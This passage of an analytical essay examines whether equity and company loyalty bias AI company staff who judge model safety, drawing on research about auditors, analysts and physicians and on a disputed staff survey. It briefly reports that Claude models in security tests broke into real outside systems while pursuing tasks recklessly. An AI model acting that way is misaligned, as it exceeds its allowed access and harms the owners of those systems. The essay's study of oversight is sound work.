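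Changing the whole firm provides a more independent review but loses more knowledge of the client. Italy has required this since 1975, normally after nine years. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found that new auditors spent about 17 percent more hours than normal on the first audit. They charged 16 percent less at first but more than made up for the discount later. The accounts were of lower quality in the first three years than in later ones. This is evidence against frequent rotation, but it does not show that Italian audits would have been better if firms had stayed for 30 years.

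Since 2016, the European Union has required large publicly traded companies to change audit firms at least every ten years. Member states can extend the limit to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or 24 if it hires two firms jointly. In the United States, three former SEC chairmen supported rotation when Congress was writing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, as Duflo and colleagues note, but Congress did not adopt it. The American audit regulator reconsidered the idea in 2011 and later dropped it after opposition in Congress.

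Rotation does little to stop a company that wants a lenient auditor from choosing one, because the client usually picks the replacement. It even gives the company a regular chance to look. The Gujarat plants already had to change auditors at least every three years, and their auditors still submitted false readings.

### Separating stock analysts from bankers

Stock analysts at investment banks publish recommendations to buy, hold or sell companies' shares. Until the early 2000s, many had a strong reason to be positive, because their colleagues wanted those companies to hire the bank to sell new shares or arrange mergers. In *Do Analyst Conflicts Matter?*, Agrawal and Chen (2008) found that analysts gave more favourable recommendations when their employers had larger conflicts of interest, measured by where the employers earned their revenue.

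At least some of this bias was deliberate. Investigators found emails in which Henry Blodget, an analyst at Merrill Lynch, disparaged shares that his firm publicly recommended. In 2003 and 2004, twelve banks agreed to settlements that separated their analysts from their investment bankers. Bankers could no longer influence analysts' pay, and the banks had to fund independent research for their customers and disclose more about their conflicts of interest. New rules from the stock exchanges and the industry's self-regulator imposed similar limits on other firms.

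Barber, Lehavy and colleagues (2006), in *Buys, Holds, and Sells*, found that buy recommendations fell from 74 percent of the total in mid-2000 to 42 percent in mid-2003. Much of that fall came before the courts approved the settlement, and share prices had collapsed in the meantime. Many firms also replaced five-step rating scales with three-step ones, so some recommendations may have changed only in name.

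A better test compares analysts who covered the same company but differed in whether their banks did business with it. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that after the reforms, analysts whose banks had such business were no more likely than others to give an optimistic recommendation, though they were still reluctant to give a pessimistic one. Optimistic recommendations also became more informative, which is consistent with analysts no longer issuing them to please bankers. In 2012, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed the research and concluded that the settlement and related rules had generally been associated with better recommendations.

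The firewall also had drawbacks. In *Regulations and Brain Drain*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2019) found that top-ranked analysts at investment banks became more likely to leave the profession or to join investment funds, which use research privately. The analysts who left had given more informative recommendations than those who stayed. Banking revenue had paid for good research as well as biased research. According to Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research*, a later study found that analysts' top picks had improved for professional investors but not for ordinary ones.

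In December 2025, the SEC agreed to end the settlement's remaining requirements, subject to court approval. The SEC's notice, *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), points to a 2015 rule from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, that still limits bankers' influence over analysts. Freshfields' *SEC Retires Global Research Analyst Settlement* describes the remaining system as based more on principles than on rigid barriers. Robert Cook, FINRA's chief executive, defends the change in *Time to Move On*, though he is also defending his own organisation's rule. No study can yet show whether analysts have become more optimistic since the change.

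### How the remedies compare

The table ranks remedies by how confidently researchers can attribute changes in judgments to them, not by the size of those changes. A remedy acts on selection if it stops the interested party from choosing who makes the judgment.

| Remedy, from strongest evidence to weakest | Basis for the ranking | Acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment with pooled pay, back-checks and accuracy bonuses | Randomised experiment with independent measurements, but the parts came as one package and most of the bias was probably deliberate | Both |
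| Limits on drug company visits and gifts | Large comparisons before and after the limits, with similar results in several studies, but hospitals and states chose their own policies | Influence |
| Separating analysts from bankers | Analysts with and without banking ties became more alike, but several rules changed during a market crash | Mainly influence, though it also changed which analysts stayed |
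| Commission bans and fiduciary duties | Sales moved away from products that paid sellers more, but most comparisons lack a good control group | Influence |
| Rotation of audit partners or firms | New partners uncover some old errors, but new firms know less about the client and the overall benefit is unclear | Influence, since clients still choose the next firm |
| Bans on selling consulting to audit clients | Consulting fees have only a weak link to poor accounts, and the bans arrived with other reforms | Influence |

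## What AI company employees stand to gain and how their judgments are used

An employee who judges the safety of an AI company's models may own millions of dollars' worth of the company, whereas a pollution auditor in Gujarat who offended a factory could lose a fee of a few hundred dollars. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026. The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

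Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports from the company's filings that employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards. At the offer price, these were worth roughly

1.8 billion × ($83 − $2.91) + 1.1 billion × $83 ≈ $235 billion.

*Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over* (Fore, 2026) gives a similar total of $232 billion, or about $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. Early employees hold much of that, so most employees probably have much less. Cameron cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and 600 hold more than $100 million, which suggests a typical holding nearer $10 million.

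New employees must stay six months before any of their equity vests (becomes theirs to keep), according to a former researcher interviewed by Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day of trading, and can sell another 35 percent after Anthropic reports its 2026 earnings. At the offer price, someone with the average $44 million would therefore still have at least $39.6 million in the company until the earnings report. A 10 percent fall in the share price would cost that person about $4 million.

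An honest judgment of one model will usually cost an employee much less than the full value of their shares, because one person's judgment seldom moves the share price that far. But people with most of their wealth in one company still have good reason to hope that its products are safe.

The seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. Fore puts each founder's stake at about $19.9 billion, so each would keep about $4 billion. The pledge reduces what they personally gain from a high share price, but they may also care how much their charities receive.

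OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had not listed its shares by October 2026 but had let employees sell some privately. According to the Chinese technology outlet 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026), about 600 people sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025. About 75 of them reached the limit of $30 million each, and the rest averaged about $8.3 million. 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI later bought back about $7 billion more. These sales reward employees and also reduce a conflict of interest, because someone who has already sold $30 million of shares has less to fear from a bad verdict or from dismissal.

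Ordinary pay is high too. OpenAI's British subsidiary employed an average of 110 people in 2025 and spent about £2.32 million on each, of which about £790,000 was wages and the rest equity, according to 东方财富网's *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑 近七成为股权奖励* (2026). Companies compete for the same people, and 36氪 reports that Meta and others have offered packages of more than $100 million. Researchers who fall out with one company may therefore find another job easily, but the next employer will probably pay them in shares too.

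Some employees seem to have chosen to keep stock in their company when they could have sold it. According to 金融界, Anthropic staff sold less stock earlier in 2026 than investors reportedly wanted to buy, possibly because they expected a better price after the listing. Like the Canadian advisers' own portfolios, this is evidence of sincere optimism. But the optimism was about the share price, and a company can make a lot of money from an unsafe model.

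### Where staff judgments enter

AI companies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model requires extra precautions. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety document that accompanied the model in February 2026, describes how Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed one. Specialist teams test the model for dangerous abilities and write a report, which another internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, criticises. The company also consults outside experts, but its Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief executive make the final decision, which determines the safeguards for the model's release.

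One threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic had set benchmark scores below which it could easily rule this out, but Opus 4.6 roughly reached them. The company therefore relied mainly on staff impressions of Opus 4.6's work on long, complex tasks and on a survey of employees. In the earlier model of an adviser valuing a share, U is the most favourable verdict that someone can defend, and it rises when a test no longer settles the question.

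AI company staff also write the risk thresholds. The commentator thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report narrowed its threshold for new biological weapons to whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts. Thezvi expects AI companies to change or sidestep a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to take precautions if a model seems dangerous without crossing it. Both responses could be sensible, but they give people with a stake more room to reach the verdict they prefer.

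Incident reviews leave similar room for judgment. When a model does something harmful, staff must decide whether it made a mistake or was misaligned, meaning roughly that it acted on aims or reasoning its makers would reject. Anthropic's August definition of misalignment depends partly on what "a reasonable person with full understanding of the situation" would find objectionable.

Some people at the top of Anthropic's structure own no shares in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust whose "financially disinterested" trustees can elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees could have requested an outside review of the August risk report, but thezvi notes that they did not.

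### A survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic used its survey again in its February 2026 risk report, where it argued that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined that argument and described how the survey worked in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May.

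Sixteen employees answered. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and surrounding software. Eleven chose the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The other five gave answers that implied more risk, and Anthropic messaged them directly to clarify their answers. It reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. The risk report then stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

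The table lists METR's main criticisms of the survey. The last two come from its original review. METR dropped them from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

| Problem | METR's rating | Would it make the model look less capable? |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer covered every probability from 0 to 50 percent | Significant | Possibly |
| Employees may be poor judges of how AI affects their work | Significant | Unclear |
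| Only 16 people answered | Minor | Unclear |
| The title and wording hinted at the expected answer | Minor | Possibly |
| Anthropic followed up only with the five who implied more risk | Minor | Possibly |
| The report counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant | Yes |
| The report left out the word "modest" | Minor | Slightly |

The coarseness of the answer options matters most. If all sixteen employees had thought there was a 40 percent chance that the model could replace a researcher, they would all have ticked "unlikely", even though a 40 percent chance is not very low. METR recommended adding an option for "less than 1 percent" or letting people write any figure.

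The survey's wording may also have influenced employees. It began by telling them that it was a main input into ruling the threshold "out or in", and its key table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

The follow-up could have biased the result even if nobody felt any pressure. Suppose one employee in five misread the question, regardless of which answer they gave. Messaging only the five who implied more risk would correct about one mistake and leave about two among the eleven who had chosen "unlikely". Checking only the unwelcome answers is typical of motivated reasoning, but it could also be innocent, because a careful safety team would want to know more about any answer that suggested danger. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it read only summaries of the conversations.

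METR also thought the argument had gaps that a better survey could not fill. A model might greatly speed up AI research without replacing researchers entirely, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. That could create many of the same dangers.

METR concluded that the evidence was inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field of research in the months since its release. It would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. METR was not fully independent because Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but Anthropic did not veto it or remove anything from it.

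### Why convenient errors prove little about money

Both of Anthropic's reporting errors made its case look stronger, but careless errors will often do that by chance. If an unbiased team's errors favour its employer half the time and a biased team's do so 80 percent of the time, each favourable error multiplies the odds of bias by 1.6 (0.8/0.5). A reader who began with even odds should put the probability of bias at about 62 percent after one such error and 72 percent after two. These figures are probably still too high, because an outside reviewer looks mainly for places where a company has overstated its case and may overlook errors in the other direction.

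Haste is a plausible alternative explanation. According to the system card, staff fixed problems with the tests for Opus 4.6 "under time pressure". The company also disclosed the five dissenting first answers and reported that some participants thought the model could already do the job with sufficiently powerful tools. It would have had little reason to publish either fact if it were trying to hide disagreement.

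Any bias could also have come from something other than money. The agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments favoured their own clients even when they were paid a fixed fee, and Anthropic's staff may want their company's safety work to look sound because they believe in it. All the participants were employees, so nobody can compare their answers with those of people who had the same access to the model but no shares.

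The financial motive may also have been weaker than it looks. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to maintain its existing level of security and to write a report on the dangers of a model with harmful aims. The company had already promised such a report for every new model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid depending on a subjective verdict. A different survey result would have been embarrassing but would not obviously have delayed the release.

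### Verdicts that went against the company

Employees of AI companies have also reached unwelcome conclusions about their products. In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Thezvi explained that the report's argument would have supported "very low", but staff chose the higher rating because they had become less certain. The report also disclosed that, for eleven months, systems used by about 50,000 people who gave feedback on the models had lacked filters against biological weapons. Thezvi found parts of the report alarming but credited the company with disclosing information it did not have to.

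Other unfavourable judgments concern hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. OpenAI rated two of its models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, "Critical" for cyber risk. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, later concluded in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that its own tests supported that rating.

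These decisions are evidence against a crude bias in which staff call every model safe. They are weaker evidence against a subtler bias, because a warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises its capabilities. The research group Epoch AI found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos Preview was a real advance in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

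Anthropic's judgment of its models' break-ins is harder to explain as advertising. During security tests in 2026, Claude models broke into real outside systems. The staff who reviewed these incidents had an excuse that many people would have accepted, because the models had been told that they were in a simulation and a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic nevertheless called the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. By then, however, nobody could dispute that the break-ins had happened, which left less room for bias. Thezvi also points out that the company had missed the problem until events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records.

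### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over his fears about AI. He had been there four months, and his equity would have started vesting in two more. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. Giving up valuable equity is good evidence that he was sincere, but it does not show that he was right about the danger or that colleagues who stayed were insincere.

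Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Those shares might gain value if customers or investors left Anthropic for OpenAI, but they would probably lose value if governments restricted the whole industry. Coxon's warnings were about AI companies in general, and in November he spoke at a protest calling for a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*), so his shares gave him a financial reason not to speak out on that issue.

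He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, though he feared that competition would force it to cut corners. He described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify continuing. That sounds more like an effect of belonging to a side than of owning shares. His departure was also a small example of selection, since Anthropic lost an employee who was worried.

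### Comparing insiders with outsiders

Comparing how AI company employees and outside researchers answer the same survey questions about risk would not isolate the effect of equity, because the groups may differ in other ways. Employees may know about unreleased models. They also chose their employer, and Anthropic may have attracted people who were already more worried about AI than outsiders, since Nolan reports that most early employees came from the AI safety community. Equity could make such people more optimistic than they would otherwise be and still leave them more worried than the average outsider.

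People outside AI companies can also be partial. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. Adler co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, and the researchers he knows are unlikely to be a random sample.

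## How far the findings carry over to AI company employees

None of this research tested people who judge the safety of AI models. The findings are evidence that equity and loyalty bias such people only to the extent that their situation resembles that of the auditors, physicians and advisers studied. In the table, a condition strengthens the analogy if it makes staff more likely to judge their company's models sincerely but too favourably.

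| Condition at AI companies | Effect on the analogy | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vague standards for "safe enough" | Strengthens | Good, though the effect of ambiguity varies widely between experiments |
| Slow or absent feedback | Strengthens | Fair, mostly indirect |
| Strong affiliation with the company | Strengthens | Good, but the effect was smaller in real debates than in the laboratory |
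| Verdicts that affect the judge's own wealth | Strengthens | Good for actions, weak for beliefs |
| Staff would share in a catastrophe | Weakens slightly | Weak, mainly one study of mortgage managers |
| Many staff joined because they feared a catastrophe | Weakens | Weak |
| Claims of danger can advertise a model's power | Weakens for some verdicts | Weak, mostly anecdotal |
| Outside researchers can check some results | Weakens | Good for pollution audits, limited for AI |
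| Equity is worth far more than a lunch | Unclear | Mixed |
| AI staff have no licensing body | Unclear | Weak |

### Conditions that favour bias

Auditors can at least consult generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), while AI companies mostly write their own safety thresholds, and experts have not agreed how small a risk of catastrophe is acceptable. In the study by Gneezy and colleagues, advisers stopped giving biased advice only when they had no justification left for it. Someone deciding whether a model is "safe enough" will nearly always be able to find a justification for a biased decision.

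Experience corrects estimates of catastrophic risk slowly. An engineer who puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 percent when it is really 1 percent would expect a 99 percent chance of ten years without one. The true chance is 90 percent, so ten years without a catastrophe would hardly reveal the tenfold error. Smaller incidents, such as the break-ins by Claude models in 2026, provide faster feedback on narrower questions.

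There is good experimental evidence that affiliation biases judgment. Debaters' beliefs shifted toward the side they were assigned after fifteen minutes of preparation, and AI company staff may spend years among colleagues who believe in the company. But safety staff often also belong to a community of researchers who worry about AI, so loyalty can bias them in either direction.

There is stronger evidence that personal wealth affects what people do than that it affects what they believe. Standard & Poor's raised its ratings after bond issuers began to pay for them, but the Indian loan officers who earned bonuses for loan volume approved more loans without clearly rating them as safer. By analogy, equity might lead an employee to approve a model they still had doubts about.

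### Conditions that work against it

An auditor can keep the fee when investors lose their savings, but AI company staff would suffer in a global catastrophe along with everyone else. How much this protects their judgment depends on the size of the risk. Let G be what an employee's shares lose if the company delays a release, D the amount by which the delay lowers the chance of a fatal catastrophe, and V the value in money that the employee puts on staying alive. A purely selfish employee gains from warning the company when

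D × V > G.

Suppose an employee holds shares worth $10 million, a delay would cut their value by 10 percent, and the employee values their own survival at $50 million. Warning the company is then in the employee's selfish interest only if the delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 2 percentage points. The chance that the warning changes the company's decision doesn't affect this threshold, because it scales the expected loss and the expected benefit equally. An employee who thought the release added a 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe would have a selfish reason to keep quiet, although few people outside the company would accept that risk. Most employees presumably care about other people too, but self-preservation alone is a weak safeguard.

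Having a personal stake in being right may not protect beliefs from bias at all. The mortgage managers had their own homes at stake and still bought near the top of the market. In Bénabou's model, sharing the losses from colleagues' mistakes can even encourage denial.

Employees who joined because they feared a catastrophe should be harder to reassure. Huang and colleagues' study offers some support, since drug company payments had no clear effect on the most altruistic physicians, though there were few of them. But altruism can also give employees a reason to want their company to prosper. One Anthropic employee who had pledged half of their equity to charity argued in an online discussion that their own shares added little bias, because colleagues' much larger holdings would go to similar causes anyway. If so, the employee's main stake in the company's success is the good that money could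 do, and they would still have that stake if they gave up their own shares.

Financial auditors know which verdict the client wants. Staff at an AI company may not know which verdict would earn them more, because a finding that a model is dangerously good at hacking can impress customers. This uncertainty applies mainly to tests of what a model can do. A finding that a model deceives its users is harder to use as a selling point, and any verdict that delays a release costs the company money.

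Outside researchers can test a model once it is public, which makes it riskier to give a verdict that can't be defended. They have more trouble checking judgments that rest on internal evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. Much of it could also plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so even evaluators with deep access had to make judgment calls. Krywko adds in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

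### Bigger stakes and no licence to lose

A $10 million holding is worth 625,000 times as much as a $16 lunch, but it is unlikely to produce 625,000 times the bias. Lunches worth $20 or less raised prescribing almost as much as payments of all sizes did, and pay had no significant effect on private valuations in Moore and colleagues' experiment. In the earlier model of an adviser valuing a share, the bias stops growing once the adviser reaches the most favourable figure they can still defend.

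No researcher has randomly given people $10 million in shares, and a life-changing sum may affect people differently from a small one, such as the price of a meal. The larger sum could make someone search harder for reassuring arguments, or tempt them to knowingly hide a problem.

AI evaluators have no licensing body, so they have no licence to lose if they shade a verdict. The lack of this deterrent should matter more for knowing bias than for sincere bias. Researchers found bias in auditors and physicians even though both are licensed. Professional norms may still help, as they seemed to when real medical and financial advisers disclosed their conflicts. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the American accountants' institute and AIUC, which certifies AI agents, have begun to offer a joint product that includes quarterly retesting. It sets standards for assessments of AI products,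 but not for the employees who judge models inside a company.

### How responsible staff can end up in an irresponsible company

A company can take risks that its employees would reject, even if none of them is biased. A global catastrophe is financially no worse for its shareholders than bankruptcy, because they lose their whole investment either way. Suppose a company will go bankrupt if it delays a model, but releasing the model has a 95 percent chance of making large profits and a 5 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe. A company that considered only money would release it. Most people would refuse, so it is unclear how such a company could keep enough staff to go ahead.

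Hiring and departures are one way a company's staff can come to have lower estimates of the risk from its work than other qualified researchers do, as in the earlier example of a company that loses its doubters faster than its believers. Suppose qualified researchers' estimates of that risk are spread evenly between 0 and 20 percent, with an average of 10. If everyone whose estimate is above 12 percent refuses to join or leaves, the average among the staff is 6 percent.

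In an online discussion, an OpenAI employee described a similar pattern, saying that many people who fear AI will cause human extinction refuse to join the company, and that those who do join often leave because of stress or because they feel sidelined. The employee knew of only one person whom OpenAI had arguably dismissed for acting on such fears, and called the circumstances complicated. This is one person's impression. Anthropic's early hiring may have had the opposite effect, but in a fast-growing company newcomers soon outnumber the first employees.

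Employees who do object also face a coordination problem. Twenty engineers who all refused to work on a release might stop it, but one who refuses alone may lose their job and delay the release by only a week. All twenty may therefore keep working while privately wishing the others would stop. Managers can unintentionally make this more likely by dividing the work so that few people see all the evidence of danger.

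Many employees also believe that their company must stay ahead because a less careful rival would otherwise take its place. That may be true of one company, but staff at several competing companies cannot all be right that theirs is the most careful. The belief is also convenient, because nobody can observe what the rival would have done.

These mechanisms need different remedies. Paying staff in cash would not bring back the people who left, and training staff to notice bias would not help twenty engineers who already agree that a release is dangerous.

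### The same accusation against the critics

Critics of AI companies can have a financial stake in the opposite conclusion, that AI is dangerous. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, depends on donors who take that warning seriously. If its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, announced that the danger was small, some donors might stop giving. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long worried about AI.

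The objection has force. If AI company staff would call their models safe and campaigners would call them dangerous regardless of the truth, neither group's opinion would be evidence about the models. Nobody can determine which side is right by pointing to motivated reasoning if the charge applies equally to both.

Many researchers who warn about AI make some money from doing so but could earn more by working for an AI company. Campaigners argue openly for one side, while an employee who decides whether a model is safe to release owes others an impartial judgment, as an outside auditor does. Despite this difference in duties, campaigners can be just as sincerely biased as anyone else who has taken a side.

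Evidence about timing can help to separate honest conviction from the influence of money. When accused of motivated reasoning, a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that works to speed up AI, pointed to sceptical comments about AI risk, dating from 2023 onwards, that the co-founder had written before planning to start a company. Yudkowsky can point to changes of mind that put his funding at risk. In 2001, he told his organisation's main financial supporter, who had backed it to build advanced AI quickly, that making AI safe might be a separate problem. He has also described a one-time gift that was partly meant to leave him free to change his mind again. Early views are evidence that later money did not create a belief, as with the Canadian advisers who liked expensive funds before they earned commissions, though the money may make the belief harder to give up.

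Readers have little need to know who paid for an argument they can check. For example, anyone can see that the answer options in Anthropic's staff survey were too coarse, whatever METR's motives for pointing it out. A speaker's interests matter most when readers have to take a judgment on trust, as they do with redacted evidence or employees' impressions of a model.

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

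Some critics of AI companies propose that employees who assess risk be paid in cash instead of equity. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) already sets a similar standard for outsiders, stating that evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate. Employees who hold shares would not meet that standard.

OpenAI's British staff received equity worth an average of about £1.5 million each in 2025. At that rate, replacing the equity of 50 risk evaluators with cash would cost about £75 million a year, a small sum for companies worth hundreds of billions.

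Equity makes a warning more credible, because the person giving it stands to lose money, but it also makes reassurance less credible. Suppose 10 percent of new models are dangerous, and equity makes evaluators demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm. The first two rows of the table are invented, and the others follow from Bayes' theorem.

| | Evaluators with cash pay | Evaluators with equity |
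|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous models they warn about | 90% | 60% |
| Share of safe models they warn about | 10% | 2% |
| Chance that a model is dangerous after a warning | 50% | 77% |
| Chance that a model is dangerous after an all-clear | 1.2% | 4.3% |

Evaluators who hold equity in the company give more convincing warnings, but they miss four times as many dangerous models as evaluators who don't. The reliability of an all-clear matters more than how convincing a warning is, because the company releases models on the basis of all-clears.

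Another objection to cash pay is that colleagues may listen more readily to an evaluator who shares their financial stake and seems loyal. Supporters reply that a company should act on the risk estimate, and that its safety process is already broken if its response depends on how much the warning cost the evaluator. The objection may still matter in practice at a company whose process is imperfect.

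Cash pay would leave other sources of bias in place. In Moore and colleagues' study, agents favoured their clients even when paid a fixed fee, and evaluators paid in cash would still fear losing their salaries. The executives who make the final decision would keep their shares unless the rule covered them too. Cash pay would therefore probably help only somewhat, but its low cost is a good reason to try it.

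A critic publicly asked Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic to work on Claude's character, why he felt comfortable taking equity when his work might lead him to conclude that further training or release was unsafe. Carlsmith accepted that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing the equity would remove much of it. But he also valued what he could donate, and the security and freedom the money would give him and his family. He decided to accept the equity for now and reconsider later, while keeping his finances secure enough that he could leave Anthropic or absorb a fall in its shares.

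That plan reduces the pressure on him without removing it. It also relies on him to notice if the equity starts to affect his judgment, and people in these studies were bad at noticing such effects. In the same exchange, the Anthropic employee who had pledged half of their equity said they almost never thought about its value when arguing internally for costly measures. Another participant replied that not thinking about money is weak evidence that it has no influence, and the research on physicians and agents supports this. The employee also thought that social surroundings distort judgment far more than equity does. The valuation experiments fit that view, but the view is a reason to address both influences rather than ignore the equity.

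Other remedies would address the bias that remains when staff are paid in cash. Evaluators could write the best case against release before giving a verdict, much as the students in the Texas case listed their own side's weaknesses. A second team could repeat a random sample of tests, and the company could fix its thresholds before seeing any results. The company could also pay bonuses for accurate forecasts that can soon be checked, such as how many hacking tasks a model will complete for outside testers, but it cannot check estimates of catastrophic risk this way. Disclosure would probably add little, because outsiders already know that staff own shares and cannot tell how much to discount their verdicts.

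### Who will choose and pay the outside auditors

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House that calls for outside assessment of their safety controls. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in early December they each agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31 and to aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by January 31, 2027.

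Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" but the government announced no way to enforce it. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The word "hire" suggests that each company will choose and pay its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the reform. Desai points out that the accord does not specify who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and could gain from stricter rules, but readers can check the accord for these gaps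 themselves.

Anthropic's first arrangement shows how hard independence is to achieve. In September it named Accenture, a consulting firm, as an evaluator that would work inside the company, and each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although the company said that pooled or government funding would be better and that neither yet exists. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and practitioners published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which holds that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture, the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, does not appear to meet that condition.

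Personal relationships could also bias METR, which now has access to Anthropic similar to an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, partly because of such relationships. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would fail the independence rules for accountants, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at will. METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey is evidence that it can reach unwelcome conclusions, but the experiments on affiliation suggest that friendships could still soften its judgments, even without any payment.

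A system closer to Gujarat's would have all six companies pay into a common fund and let a public body assign the auditors. It would also need repeat tests and auditors skilled enough to run them. Repeat tests would work well for measurable abilities such as hacking, but two careful evaluators could still disagree widely about the overall risk of a catastrophe.

Until such a fund exists, companies could at least meet another of the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions by bringing in several evaluation organisations and letting them publish their disagreements. A company would then have to find several lenient evaluators instead of one, and an evaluator who overlooked a danger would risk being exposed by the others.
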